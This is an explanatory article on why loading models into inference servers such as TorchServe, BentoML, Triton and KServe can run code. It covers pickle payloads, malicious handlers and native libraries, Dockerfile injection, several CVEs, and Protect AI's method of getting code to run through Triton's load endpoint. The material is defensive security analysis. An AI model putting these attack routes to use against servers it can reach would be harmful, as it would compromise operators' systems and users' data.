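# Runtime Model Loading as Code Execution in Inference Servers

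## What inference servers load and why loading can run code

An inference server is a program that holds trained machine-learning models in memory and runs them for other applications. An application sends it an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, and the server returns the model's output, which may be a label, a number or more text. If a company built the model into each application instead, every application would need its own copy. In his Hackfest talk *Inference Servers* (2024), Pratik Amin, a security consultant at Kroll, compared inference servers to Apache Tomcat, a long-established web server, in that each is one back end that many front ends share.

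Before an inference server can answer requests, it has to load a model, which means reading the model's files and building something it can run. Many servers can do this on request, without a restart. Many models contain code, or files that make code run when a program reads them, so whoever decides what the server loads can also decide what code runs on it. Amin writes in an abstract for Hackfest that loading a new model "is in effect code execution".

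### Loading without a restart

Graphics processors (GPUs) are expensive, and demand for any one model goes up and down. *PhOSv1* (2026), a paper on keeping idle models ready in memory, describes providers that host many models from different vendors on one shared cluster, because no single model dominates demand. When requests for a model rise, a scheduler finds idle GPUs, starts the serving software and loads the weights. When requests fall, it reassigns GPUs to other models. Some systems pack models more tightly. *WarmServe* (2025) loads the weights of several models onto one GPU in advance, so that whichever gets a burst of requests can start quickly. Aegaeon, a system surveyed in *ModelLess* (2026), can switch a GPU between models from one output token to the next.

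Smaller installations work similarly. On the Austrian research cluster described in *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026), some models stay in memory permanently. The rest load when first requested and unload when idle. A model's first load includes downloading its weights.

Updates are another reason. A restart would interrupt everyone who uses any model on the machine, which is hard to justify when one team wants to replace one model. Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, therefore loads new models in the background while the existing ones keep answering requests (NVIDIA, *Model Management*). *FlashBoot* (2026) gives crashes as a further reason, since a replacement server has to fill its memory again before it can answer requests.

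Most of this is reloading models that the operator has already chosen. Reloading them requires a fast way to move large blocks of numbers, but it doesn't require the server to accept new code from whoever asks. The security problem starts when the same loading mechanism also accepts models that nobody has examined.

### Weights, architecture and code

People use the word "model" for three different things. The weights are the numbers that training produced, often billions of them. The architecture describes how to combine those numbers by specifying the layers, their order and their sizes. The code carries out the calculation, and often also prepares the inputs and formats the outputs.

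File formats differ in how much of a model they store and how they store it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) distinguishes formats that contain everything needed to rebuild a model from formats that contain only part of it, such as the weights. It also distinguishes formats that store code objects directly from formats that describe the model as data, for example in JSON.

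*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that some models ship with code because a configuration file can't fully describe them. Early neural networks used standard layers, so a configuration file was enough. But a researcher who invents a new way of encoding word positions must either publish Python code with the weights or leave every user to write that code again. The practice is common enough that the study could analyse around 45,000 repositories with custom code from five model-sharing platforms.

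Whether a model's architecture is safe to load depends on what the loading program does with the description. ONNX, an exchange format for models, builds its descriptions from a limited set of mathematical operations, which makes arbitrary code execution unlikely. TensorFlow's SavedModel format also stores a graph of operations, but TensorFlow's developers call it insecure for untrusted models. In Keras, another machine-learning library, Digregorio and colleagues found that the loader would look up functions named in a model's JSON file, which held only text, and run them with almost no check that they were really layers. Keras 3.9 restricted the lookup to a short list of trusted modules.

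A file containing only weights avoids this, but Digregorio and colleagues write that such files "merely shift the trust problem". The architecture code still has to come from somewhere, and if it comes from the same untrusted source as the weights, the user is no safer.

### Four ways that loading runs code

The clearest case is a Python file that comes with the model. When Python imports a file, it runs the file's top-level statements before anyone calls a function in it. Many servers import a handler this way. A handler is Python code, shipped with a model, that prepares inputs, calls the model and formats outputs. Remote code also runs on import. It consists of Python files in a model repository that a library downloads and imports while loading the model, usually after the user has agreed through a setting such as trust_remote_code. Siddiq and colleagues point out that these files run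 with the same privileges as any other local Python process.

Code can also run when Python reads a pickle. Pickle is Python's built-in method for turning objects into bytes and back, and the machine-learning library PyTorch has long used it for model files. A pickle file resembles a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. An instruction can name a function and its arguments, and Python will then import the function and call it. Some objects can only be rebuilt this way, and a programmer can specify which function to call through a method called `__reduce__`. But by default the unpickler accepts any function it can import, including those that run system commands, and calls it during loading, whether or not anyone ever uses the model. Python's *pickle* documentation warns readers never to unpickle data from an untrusted source. It also shows how to limit the lookup to approved names,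 which amounts to a class allowlist, a list of the code objects that a model file may refer to when it is loaded. PyTorch's weights-only loading mode works on this principle.

Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public collection of models, designed the safetensors format to store only weights. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that a file has a JSON header of at most 100 megabytes, which describes the arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The file has no place to name a function for the reader to call, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* page states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. The software that reads the file could still have bugs, so Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid the security firm Trail of Bits to look for them. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become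 the default* reports the results. Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face's site. However, a model repository can also contain a Python file, and the safetensors format does not protect a server that imports it.

A third route is the native library, a file of compiled machine code that the operating system loads directly into a running process. Triton uses native libraries for its backends, the components that execute particular kinds of model. As of May 2024, according to Triton's backend documentation, the server looked for a backend's library in the model's own folders first and in the server-wide folder last. It then called the library's start-up function, if there was one, as part of loading the model. Anyone who could write to a model's folder could therefore supply machine code along with the model. The arrangement in NVIDIA's *Custom Operations* is stricter but less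 convenient, because the operator names the library when starting the server and manages it separately from the models. A class allowlist does not stop a hostile native library, because the library never passes through the unpickler.

Finally, a model may need Python packages that the server lacks. According to PyTorch's configuration guide, TorchServe, the project's inference server, lets a user supply a requirements file with the model. The server can then install the packages listed, usually with pip. Pip's *Secure installs* states that by default pip runs arbitrary code from the packages it installs. This code is often a set-up script inside a source package. *Use “pip install” safely* recommends binary packages, which pip only unpacks and moves into place, although their code still runs when something imports it. Pip can also check each package against a fingerprint, or hash, in the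 requirements file. This catches tampering on the way from the package index, but it doesn't help if the attacker wrote the requirements file, because the hashes will match the attacker's own packages.

### The inference interface and the management interface

Inference servers usually have separate addresses for running models and for managing them. The inference interface takes inputs and returns outputs, while the management interface lets an operator add, remove and list models. TorchServe, which its developers no longer maintain, puts inference on port 8080 and management on port 8081, with a separate access token for each, according to PyTorch's *Management API*. An operator can open the inference port to the public and keep the management port for a few administrators.

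Closing the management port does not always prevent someone from loading a model. A loading interface is any route by which someone can get a server to load a model, such as an API endpoint, a watched folder, an entry in a model registry or a deployment file. In Triton's polling mode, the server rejects load requests over the network, but it checks a folder at intervals and loads whatever has changed there. Anyone who can write to that folder can therefore, in effect, load a model.

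### Design and bugs

When someone loads a model that contains a handler, the server runs the handler's code by design, as documented. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* warns that allowing changes to the model repository while Triton is running can lead to arbitrary code execution, and that Triton has no security sandbox for model or backend code. No patch will remove this behaviour. NVIDIA advises leaving dynamic updates off, as they are by default, or letting only trusted people make them.

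Triton's vendor can fix bugs in the server, but a patched server still runs the code in the models it loads. In September 2025 the Abu Dhabi financial centre ADGM passed on a warning about CVE-2025-23316, a Triton flaw with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. An attacker could run code on the server by manipulating the model name in a request to the model control interface. Upgrading Triton fixed the flaw. The security company Protect AI had earlier found that an attacker could overwrite arbitrary files through Triton's interface for managing models in versions before 2.40, but only if the operator had switched on dynamic loading.

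People do not always agree on whether a problem counts as a vulnerability. Keras has a "safe mode" that should refuse certain embedded code, but Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras silently ignored the setting for models in an older file format. Google's security team declined to fix this, saying it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary. The Keras maintainers changed the code in version 3.11.3 in response to the same report, and the flaw received a CVE number, the public identifier for a software vulnerability.

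### Three attackers

The value of a defence depends on the attacker. One kind of attacker is an outside caller who can reach the loading interface but has no credentials. Attacks by such a caller were easy in 2024, when Amin wrote in the Hackfest abstract that most inference servers had no authentication by default and that some accepted connections from other machines.

An authorised loader is anyone who has permission to load models or has stolen credentials that grant it. This could be a dishonest employee, a customer on a shared cluster, or a stranger with a leaked token. The server treats them all as legitimate users.

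An artifact author controls a model that a trusted operator chooses to load, and never needs to contact the server. Digregorio and colleagues assume an attacker who can make and distribute model files but cannot touch the victim's machine or its settings. Siddiq and colleagues describe how an attacker could publish an altered copy of a popular model, hijack a respected maintainer's account, or tamper with the files during download or in a local cache. It is harder to determine how common such models are. Digregorio and colleagues cite a Protect AI scan that had flagged 51,700 models by April 2025, but the scan counted anything "unsafe or suspicious". They also cite three months of monitoring on Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models, which is far fewer but enough to show that the attack is real.

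Suppose a hospital requires a token for every request to its server's management interface, so the server rejects outside callers who find the port. A data scientist with a valid token then loads a public model for transcribing doctors' notes, and the model's handler sends the server's passwords to the model's author. The token check doesn't prevent this because the person making the request is not the attacker. If the hospital then restricts the server to models from its own storage, the server can no longer load the model directly from the internet. But the data scientist, or anyone who has stolen the data scientist's account, can still copy the model into that storage.

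## Model archives with their own code: TorchServe and BentoML

TorchServe and BentoML both package a model with the Python code that serves it. TorchServe can fetch a new package over the network while it is running, whereas somebody has to build and deploy a BentoML package before it can answer requests.

### The .mar archive

TorchServe users pack each model into a single .mar file with a command-line tool, the model archiver, which takes a file of weights and a handler. According to PyTorch's *Custom Service*, the user can add a Python file that defines the model's architecture, and any number of extra files. An image classifier, for example, usually needs a table that turns class numbers into names. The archive can also include a requirements file, and it has a manifest, a short JSON file that names the handler.

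Since TorchServe 0.8.0, an archive can also hold a settings file. For large models, PyTorch's *Model loading* recommends keeping the weights outside the archive and putting only their path in the settings file. Scanning such an archive for malicious content will therefore check the code but not the weights.

An archive doesn't need its own handler, because the manifest can name one of TorchServe's default handlers for image classification, text classification, object detection or image segmentation. Developers who need something different usually extend a default handler and change only how it prepares inputs or formats outputs. PyTorch's *Security Policy* states that TorchServe executes whatever Python the archive contains, and that users should either audit that code or get it from a source they trust.

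### Registering a model, step by step

TorchServe has two halves. A Java front end receives requests and keeps track of the models, and Python processes called workers run them.

To register a model, a caller sends a request to the management port, or to a second management port, 7071, when using gRPC. The caller gives the archive's location and can also choose a name for the model, the number of workers to start, and a handler to use instead of the one in the manifest, according to PyTorch. The last releases of TorchServe reject the request unless the caller has a token and the operator has enabled registration.

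The location can be a web address or a file in the model store, the folder where the server keeps its archives. If it is a web address, the front end downloads the archive into the store. The front end then unpacks the archive into a folder. No code from the archive has run yet.

A requirements file gives the archive's author the first chance to run code. TorchServe installs the listed packages only if the operator has turned on a setting that is off by default. According to PyTorch's *Advanced configuration*, users can put their own packages in the archive and list them in the requirements file, so the author doesn't need to publish them anywhere. PyTorch's *TorchServe internals* places this installation in the front end's registration code, so a package's set-up code can run before any worker exists.

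TorchServe then needs a worker to run the model's handler. By default it creates none at registration, so it lists the model but does not run the handler. This gives little protection, because a caller can request a worker in the registration request or in a later request to the same port.

The worker is a separate Python process that waits for a load command from the front end. In PyTorch's *Source code for ts.model_service_worker*, the command contains the path of the model's folder and the name of the handler, if any. The worker passes both to a model loader, which imports the handler. A custom handler's top-level statements run during the import, giving the author a second chance to execute code. TorchServe then calls the handler's `initialize` method, which normally builds the model and reads its weights. This gives the author a third chance to execute code, even if the handler isn't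 malicious.

The security firm Kroll demonstrated this in 2024 with two archives that both used TorchServe's own image-classification handler. Its researchers started from SqueezeNet, a small image-recognition model in TorchServe's examples. For one archive, they edited the Python file that defines the architecture so that building the model also ran a system command, which printed the server's list of user accounts to the log. The model still worked, classifying a photograph of a kitten as "tabby", with "lynx" a close second, so checking its predictions would not have revealed the change.

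In the other archive, Kroll put the code in the SqueezeNet weights file, which is a zip archive containing a pickle. The researchers used Fickling, a tool for analysing and altering pickles, to add an instruction that printed a line of text. The line appeared in the log under the worker's name, so the code had run in the worker's process as it loaded the model.

The two archives need different checks. A reviewer who reads every Python file will catch the edited architecture but miss the altered pickle, which PyTorch's weights-only mode can stop. That mode can't stop the edited architecture. Kroll says registration can be abused in at least these two ways, and suspects that workflow archives have similar problems. According to PyTorch, a workflow archive describes how to combine several models, and callers register it by location on the same port.

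After loading an archive, TorchServe runs the author's code again for every prediction by calling the handler's `handle` method. A malicious handler could read users' inputs, change the answers, or do nothing until it receives a particular input. Loading the archive once on a test machine would not reveal a handler that waits for a particular input.

The server's settings partly determine what the code can reach. By default, workers can read all of the server's environment variables, which often include cloud credentials. The operator can hide variables whose names match a pattern. Kroll tested this and found that neither code in a handler nor code in a pickle could read the hidden variables. The setting covers only environment variables, so a password in a file needs other protection.

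### Why patches don't settle the matter

Kroll also reported two vulnerabilities in TorchServe, both fixed in version 0.11.0. Kroll treated the ability to run code by registering a model as separate from these vulnerabilities, writing that it "simply is how this application is designed". Not everyone accepts that distinction. Oligo Security had already publicised many of the same risks under the name ShellTorch.

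PyTorch says on the project's page that it plans no further updates, bug fixes or security patches for TorchServe. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the code repository as archived, with its last change on August 6, 2025. The lack of patches matters mainly for ordinary bugs like the two that Kroll found, since no patch was going to stop TorchServe from running handlers. If someone discovers another such bug, operators will have to fix it themselves or move to different software. The project's page still describes TorchServe as the default way to serve PyTorch models on Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI, so there are probably many old installations.

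### What a Bento contains

BentoML is a Python library for turning models into web services. Its packages are called Bentos, and BentoML's *Packaging for deployment* lists their contents as source code, Python dependencies, models and configuration. The main source code is the Service, a Python class that defines which requests the application accepts and what it does with them. A Service is much closer to being the server itself than a TorchServe handler, which plugs into a prewritten PyTorch server.

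A developer creates a Bento with the `bentoml build` command. By default, according to BentoML's *Bento build options*, the command packs every file in the project folder except those that the developer excludes. The finished Bento has one folder for the code, one for descriptions of the Service's interface, and one for files that specify its environment. The developer can write this specification in Python or in a configuration file, often named bentofile.yaml. It can include:

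- Python packages, including packages from GitHub repositories
- operating-system packages
- environment variables
- a set-up script
- a template for the Dockerfile, the list of instructions from which Docker builds a container image

*Bentos*, from BentoML's older documentation, compares building a Bento to the build process in traditional software development, which turns source files into something ready to deploy. The comparison is fair, and it also applies to security, since a downloaded application isn't harmless just because a build tool packaged it.

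### When a Bento's code runs

Some of the project's code runs during the build. BentoML adds the project folder to Python's import path and imports the Service's file to generate the interface descriptions. The import runs the file's top-level statements on the machine of the person who started the build. That person usually wrote the code, but the risk is greater for someone who downloads a stranger's project and builds it to see what it does.

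Other people receive the Bento already built. They can import it from an archive, which BentoML copies into a local folder called the Bento store. Copying the files doesn't require running any of them.

The next command, `bentoml containerize`, generates a Dockerfile and has Docker build an image from it. Docker installs the packages and then runs the set-up script, which may be a shell script or a Python program. BentoML's example script downloads language data. Both steps run inside a build container, which has its own file system.

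Finally, when someone starts the container, Python imports the Service again and the Service loads its models. Its methods then run whenever a request arrives. At this stage the Bento's author controls the entire application, including what it does with users' data.

None of these steps involves a bug, but BentoML has also had many bugs, which fall into two groups that call for different responses.

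### Bugs that let a request run code

The most dangerous bugs let someone run code on a server by sending it an input, and were unrelated to loading a Bento. GitLab's *CVE-2024-2912* (2024) describes an early case in which an attacker could send a specially made serialized object to any valid endpoint of a BentoML application, and the application would run commands while decoding it.

Almost the same problem appeared in BentoML a year later. BentoML accepted pickled Python objects as inputs and unpickled them without checking their contents. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-27520* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and traces it to `serde.py` in versions 1.3.4 to 1.4.2. An attacker needed no account, according to OSV's *GHSA-33xw-247w-6hmc* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database. Version 1.4.3 fixed the flaw.

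A second series of bugs affected runners. In BentoML's older design, the Service could run a model in a separate process, the runner, which had its own small server. GitLab's *CVE-2024-9070* (2025) covers a bug in how the runner decoded requests with more than one argument, in versions up to 1.3.4.post1. The next bug, CVE-2025-32375, also scored 9.8. It affected versions from 1.0.0 until the fix in 1.4.8, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32375* (2025). In the demonstration reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-7v4r-c989-xh26*, the request's headers selected how to decode its body, and pickle was one of the options.

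Pickle is convenient for exchanging Python objects between two parts of one application, but it is not a reasonable choice when strangers can reach one of those parts. The demonstration used a separately started runner that accepted connections from other machines, so a runner that accepts connections only from its own Service is much less exposed.

Upgrading is the right response to all these bugs. People requesting predictions are supposed to send data, so BentoML can stop them from sending code without removing anything they need.

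### Bugs in importing and building

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Bentoml package* lists eight advisories for 2026. All eight concern importing, building or deploying Bentos, and they mostly affect people who handle someone else's Bento.

One vulnerability affected the import step. BentoML checked that each file in an archive would land inside the destination folder, but it did not check where symbolic links (files that point to another location) led. A malicious archive could create a link to somewhere outside the folder and then write through it. According to *Bentoml* on the vulnerability tracker vuln.today, this let the archive's author overwrite any file that the BentoML process could write to, in versions before 1.4.36. Importing should only have stored files, but an attacker who can overwrite a program or a start-up script can usually get code to run later.

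Two others copied the victim's files into the Bento during a build. If the victim then published the Bento, it could expose private keys or passwords.

The largest group involves the Dockerfile. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33744* (2026) describes how BentoML copied the list of operating-system packages into the Dockerfile without checking it, so commands hidden in a package name ran during the build. Version 1.4.37 fixed this for Dockerfiles, but the same mistake remained in the code for deploying to BentoCloud, the company's hosting service, where the commands would run on the build machines. Researchers then found that the names of environment variables could inject instructions into the Dockerfile, which OSV's *CVE-2026-44346* (2026) lists as fixed in 1.4.39. The name of the base image had the same problem. In October 2026, vuln.today added another case, in an older Dockerfile template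 still present in 1.4.39.

These bugs can be counted as vulnerabilities because they make code in a Bento harder to find, even though a Bento's author can already supply a set-up script that Docker runs during the same build. A careful person might read the set-up script and the Service before containerizing a stranger's Bento, but skip a list of package names. Lutra Security likewise notes in its entry that users don't expect those values to act as shell commands.

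One of the 2026 bugs let a Bento's author run code outside the build container. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-35044* (2026), BentoML before 1.4.38 processed a Bento's Dockerfile template with Jinja2, a templating language, without turning on Jinja2's sandbox, so Python code in the template could run on the victim's own machine. An advisory reproduced by the security company Corgea contrasts this with a Bento's ordinary build commands, which run inside the build container. The template code ran before Docker started, so someone using a container to keep an unfamiliar Bento away from their files would have lost that protection.

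Despite this difference, the template bug and the environment-variable bug both have a severity score of 8.8. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44346* (2026) describes the commands from the environment-variable bug as running on the host, but they are Dockerfile build instructions, which Docker normally executes inside the build container. They can probably reach less than that description suggests, although they could still steal secrets available to the build or tamper with the finished image.

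### Who can trigger loading

When registration is on, a caller who passes TorchServe's token check, if there is one, can load a new model with a network request. No one at the organisation running the server has to do anything, and the caller may have written the archive. Even with registration off, TorchServe can load archives from its model store at start-up, so anyone who can change that folder or the start-up settings can add code.

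BentoML's packaging process has no equivalent request. The code changes when someone builds and deploys a new Bento, and a person who can only reach the running service gets predictions. To run code, that person needs a bug like the ones in `serde.py` and the runner. Without one, they have to become either an authorised loader, for example by stealing the credentials of an automated deployment system, or an artifact author whose Bento someone else agrees to containerize.

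Attackers seem to prefer bugs they can exploit directly. vuln.today publishes EPSS scores, which estimate the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. It lists 87.3% for the `serde.py` bug and 67.3% for the later runner bug, compared with 0.2% for the October Dockerfile bug and roughly zero for the import bug. These scores probably understate the danger from malicious packages somewhat, since mass scanning of servers is easier to observe than one bad file sent to one team. Still, the gap is large enough that an operator with an outdated BentoML server on the internet should upgrade it before worrying about Bentos from untrusted sources.

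If a shop serves its product recommendation model with TorchServe, and leaves the management port open with no token, an attacker can put a malicious archive on a website and have the server load it at any time. With a patched BentoML service, the attacker would have to get a developer to accept a malicious Bento or take over the shop's deployment account. That is harder, but an attacker who succeeds can replace the whole recommendation service, including the code that receives customers' requests.

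## Backends and containers chosen at load time: Triton and KServe

In Triton and KServe, whoever supplies a model can also choose the software that runs it, whereas TorchServe runs every archive in the same kind of Python worker. A Triton model comes with a short configuration file that names a backend, and one available backend runs an ordinary Python file. KServe is an open-source system for running models on Kubernetes, which manages containers across a group of machines. A KServe deployment file can name an entire container image.

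### Triton's model repository

Triton reads models from a model repository, a folder that the operator specifies when starting the server. According to NVIDIA's *Model Repository*, each model has a subfolder containing a configuration file, config.pbtxt, and a folder for each version. The operator can specify several repositories, including ones in cloud storage, where people may be able to change the files without access to the server.

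The configuration file describes the model's inputs, outputs and maximum batch size. According to NVIDIA's *Model Configuration*, it must also specify a platform, a backend or both, although Triton can generate the configuration for some models. For example, an ONNX model would normally use the ONNX Runtime backend, and a TensorRT model the TensorRT backend.

With the Python backend, the "model" is a Python file that defines a class called `TritonPythonModel`. The class must have an `execute` method to answer requests, and can also have an `initialize` method for setup and a `finalize` method for cleanup. The file doesn't have to contain or load any weights.

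Developers use the Python backend to prepare inputs, format outputs, or run a PyTorch script without first converting it to another format. NVIDIA's *Business Logic Scripting* says that some applications also need loops and conditions between one model and the next. A Python model can provide these because its `execute` method can send requests to other models on the same server. A malicious Python model could also send such requests, including to models that the operator has hidden from outside users.

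### What runs during a load

When Triton loads a model, it first finds the backend named in the model's configuration. If no loaded model is using that backend yet, Triton loads the backend's native library into its own process and calls the library's start-up function. It then sets up the model and one or more instances (copies that can work in parallel). Triton's backend documentation lists optional start-up functions for the model and for each instance, so a native library can run code at several points before the first prediction.

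The Python backend is itself a native library. It starts a helper program, which imports the model's Python file and calls `initialize`. As with a TorchServe handler, the import runs the file's top-level statements. NVIDIA's *Python-based Backends* encourages authors to write an `auto_complete_config` function, which fills in missing configuration details. Triton calls it before `initialize`, unless the operator has turned off automatic completion. A reviewer therefore has to read the whole file, not only `initialize`.

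The helper program runs separately from the main Triton process, but this doesn't make it a sandbox. NVIDIA warns that a model's code can use whatever files, credentials and network connections its process can reach.

Unloading a model doesn't necessarily remove all of its code. Triton calls the model's clean-up functions but keeps the backend's native library in memory until the server exits, even if no other model needs it. An operator who discovers a hostile native library should therefore replace the running server rather than just unload the model.

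### A load request that contains the model

In explicit mode, Triton lets callers load and unload models over the network. The simplest load request contains only a model's name, and Triton looks for that model in its repository. A caller can also send a new configuration and even the model's files.

NVIDIA's *tritonclient.http*, the reference for a Python library that sends requests to Triton, describes how a caller can supply a model's files in the request to load it. The caller sends file paths and their contents, which form the folder from which Triton loads the model, and must also send a configuration. One request can therefore choose the Python backend and provide the Python file for it to run.

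Attacking Triton this way takes less preparation than attacking TorchServe, where the caller has to put an archive on a website or in the model store. The caller needs neither a website nor write access to Triton's model repository. A list of approved download addresses would not prevent the attack, because Triton doesn't download anything here.

Triton also accepts load and prediction requests at the same address, and NVIDIA's client library sends both through one connection. TorchServe, by contrast, has a separate management port that an operator can close. To block load requests but still serve predictions, a Triton operator can leave explicit mode off, filter requests through a proxy, or use Triton's settings for restricting parts of its interface.

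The configuration in a request can do harm even when no files come with it. An ADGM advisory describes CVE-2026-24147, a bug that let an attacker obtain information or disrupt the server by uploading a model configuration. Its severity score was only 4.8, and Triton 26.02 fixed it.

### How Protect AI stopped needing the bug

The best evidence that patching doesn't solve this problem comes from Protect AI. On September 20, 2023, l1k3beef, a member of huntr, a community that looks for bugs in machine-learning software, reported that Triton's load endpoint could overwrite files anywhere on the server. The report included a demonstration that didn't work. Protect AI's researchers thought the report resembled real bugs they had seen elsewhere, and they got the demonstration to work after small changes.

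Triton failed to check that the file paths in a load request stayed inside the model's folder. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-31036 Detail* classifies this as a path traversal that affected servers running in explicit mode. An attacker could overwrite system files to crash the service, or quietly replace a running model with a slightly different one.

Running code was harder. An attacker could alter a file that runs at login, but would then have to wait for someone to log in. They could also replace the keys that control remote logins, but that would work only if the machine ran an SSH server. Many inference containers don't have one, and people rarely log in to them, so the bug was probably less useful to attackers than the phrase "overwrite any file" suggests.

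The researchers wanted a method that didn't depend on anyone logging in. They first planned to write a malicious pickled model to the server and then load it. While reading about Triton, they found the Python backend, which let them use a configuration file and a short Python file instead. They then realised they didn't need the bug to deliver these files, because the load endpoint accepts a model's files by design.

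Protect AI built both methods into a module for Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to try known attacks on their own systems. Both methods gave the attacker control of the server. The module's default method used only documented features of the load endpoint and worked on the latest version of Triton at the time. The other method relied on the file-overwrite bug, so upgrading to version 2.40 stopped it but not the default method.

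Protect AI describes the default method as fileless, meaning it doesn't leave a malicious model on disk. An operator who monitors only the model repository for changes could therefore miss the attack.

The module works only if the server is in explicit mode and the attacker can reach the load endpoint. Protect AI calls such deployments "nonstandard" but doesn't estimate how many there are. Explicit mode may be more common than that suggests, because Triton's quick-start instructions for release 26.04 turn it on. They also connect the container directly to the host's network. Someone who copies the example into production will have a server that accepts load requests, and a firewall may be its only protection against outside access.

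NVIDIA's developers fixed the bug quickly and wrote a guide to deploying Triton securely. Protect AI's main advice is to avoid explicit mode in production and to check whether existing servers use it. For operators who need explicit mode, Protect AI suggests removing the Python backend and changing Triton so it can't load formats such as pickle. Protect AI is right to say only that this "may" reduce the risk.

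### What removing the Python backend achieves

Removing the Python backend takes away the easiest way to run code through a load request, and it also removes a component that has had serious bugs of its own. According to ADGM, CVE-2025-23316, the flaw involving manipulated model names, was in the Python backend. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at the security company Wiz combined three other flaws in that backend to take complete control of a Triton server without credentials.

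Deleting the Python backend's files can disable other backends that need it. For example, Triton's backend for vLLM, a popular engine for running language models, is a Python script that relies on the Python backend to communicate with the server.

An operator might be able to remove the general-purpose Python backend and still keep vLLM. A backend such as vLLM can have its own copy of the Python backend's supporting files, and Triton then takes the Python script from the backend's folder rather than from the model's. NVIDIA offers this arrangement for backends that need a different version of Python, not as a security measure, so anyone relying on it should test it first. It also wouldn't block code that vLLM itself might import while loading a model.

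Native libraries are a more serious gap. The files in a load request form a model folder, and as of May 2024 Triton looked in that folder first for a backend's library. An attacker might therefore be able to send compiled code instead of Python, although Protect AI doesn't report testing this. Blocking the usual library filenames would not be a reliable defence, because model configurations have been able to specify a different name since release 24.01.

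Other model formats can also carry risks, including the SavedModel files the TensorFlow backend accepts. Triton also has a backend for DALI, NVIDIA's library for preparing images and other inputs. ADGM lists a 2026 flaw in DALI, CVE-2026-24156, in which reading untrusted data might lead to code execution.

Starting from the backends an operator needs is probably better than starting from a list of dangerous ones. NVIDIA's build script lets operators compile Triton with only the backends they select. A company that serves only ONNX models has little reason to keep the other backends, and removing them would leave an attacker much less to exploit. The company would still need to prevent callers from supplying their own backends.

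### From a KServe manifest to a running container

KServe usually loads a model by starting a new server for it. The user writes a manifest, a short text file that defines an InferenceService. In an example from KServe, the manifest specifies the model's name (iris-model), its type (scikit-learn), and the location of its files (`model-registry://iris/v1`). Scikit-learn is a Python library for machine learning, and people often save its models with pickle.

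The user submits the manifest to the Kubernetes API, which checks whether the user is allowed to create an InferenceService. KServe's controller, a program that watches for new manifests, then arranges for Kubernetes to create a pod. A pod is a group of containers that share a network address and can share files.

The storage initializer container runs first and downloads the model to a folder that the model server can read, often `/mnt/models`. According to KServe, the initializer can log in to private storage, and KServe can obtain models from sources including Git repositories, Hugging Face, Kubernetes storage volumes and container images. Downloading files should not run any code in them. When the storage initializer finishes, Kubernetes starts the model server, which loads the files and can run whatever code their format allows.

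An administrator can add new kinds of address by defining a ClusterStorageContainer, which maps an address prefix to the container image that fetches the model. In the iris example, the image comes from Kubeflow, a related open-source project. According to Kubeflow's *Model Registry Custom Storage Initializer*, the container reads the model's name and version from the address, then looks up the original location in a model registry.

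The manifest therefore doesn't determine where the files come from. Someone who can edit the registry entry may be able to redirect the download without any Kubernetes permissions. An attacker could also target the program that fetches the files. The example uses the image's `latest` tag, so whoever publishes a new version can change what runs during later downloads.

KServe may download a model's files again long after the original deployment. As of 2024, KServe installed Knative by default, which can shut down all of a model's pods when the model is idle and start new ones when requests return. Each new pod runs the storage initializer again. If someone has replaced the files in the meantime, an ordinary prediction request can cause KServe to load the replacements, even though nobody has submitted a new manifest.

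### Serving runtimes and custom predictors

For common formats, KServe uses a serving runtime to select the program that runs the downloaded model. A serving runtime is a template that specifies which container image can serve which kinds of model. Several of KServe's standard runtimes are based on MLServer, an inference server from Seldon. Triton is another option.

A user who chooses a standard runtime can still supply code if the runtime accepts it. With Triton, for instance, the downloaded files can include a configuration that selects the Python backend. Disabling changes to Triton's model repository after startup doesn't prevent this, because the malicious model is already there when Triton starts.

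A custom predictor gives the user more direct control because the user specifies a container image in the manifest instead of a model format. In KServe's example, a developer packages a Python application as an image, with a file that specifies the start-up command, and puts the image's name in the manifest. Seldon recommends the same approach for servers that KServe's standard runtimes don't cover, and notes that the manifest gives users "full control" over the containers.

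Anyone who can create an InferenceService can therefore run an image of their choice, unless a separate cluster rule restricts images. The container is supposed to answer KServe's prediction requests, but Kubernetes has to start it before anyone can check that it does, so an image that searches the network for passwords would run just as a legitimate model server would.

Administrators can easily miss this, because Kubernetes has separate permissions for InferenceServices and pods. Letting data scientists create InferenceServices but not pods does little to confine them to serving models, since KServe's controller has permission to create workloads and does so on their behalf.

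This does not make KServe unusually dangerous by Kubernetes standards, because anyone who can create an ordinary deployment can also choose its image. However, organisations may grant permission to "deploy a model" more freely than permission to run any program.

An outside caller has less opportunity to attack KServe than an exposed Triton server, because the Kubernetes API normally requires credentials. The more likely attackers are someone authorised to load models who submits a hostile manifest, and someone who builds a malicious model or container image that another person deploys.

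KServe can also add models to servers that are already running. Its resource reference describes a TrainedModel resource, which attaches a model to an existing InferenceService, and built-in adapters for managing models in Triton and MLServer. KServe recommends ModelMesh, which works this way, for large collections of models that change often.

Seldon's *Model Repository API* shows MLServer listing, unloading and reloading models over the network, through an interface that follows Triton's. If another program in the cluster can reach a server's loading interface, it may be able to load a model without going through the Kubernetes API. Kubernetes would then be unable to check whether the program has permission to deploy models.

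### Kubernetes settings that limit the damage

Once hostile code is running in a pod, the harm it can do depends largely on the pod's settings. One is the service account, the identity the pod uses to contact the Kubernetes API. Role-based access control determines what each account may do. A model server seldom needs to create other pods or read passwords, so NVIDIA advises giving Triton's account as few permissions as possible.

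Someone who can create a pod in a namespace, a separate area of a cluster, can usually attach any of the passwords and keys stored there or select another of its service accounts. KServe passes many pod settings through from the manifest, so putting experimental models in the same namespace as a payment system would be a mistake, even if the models' usual account has few permissions.

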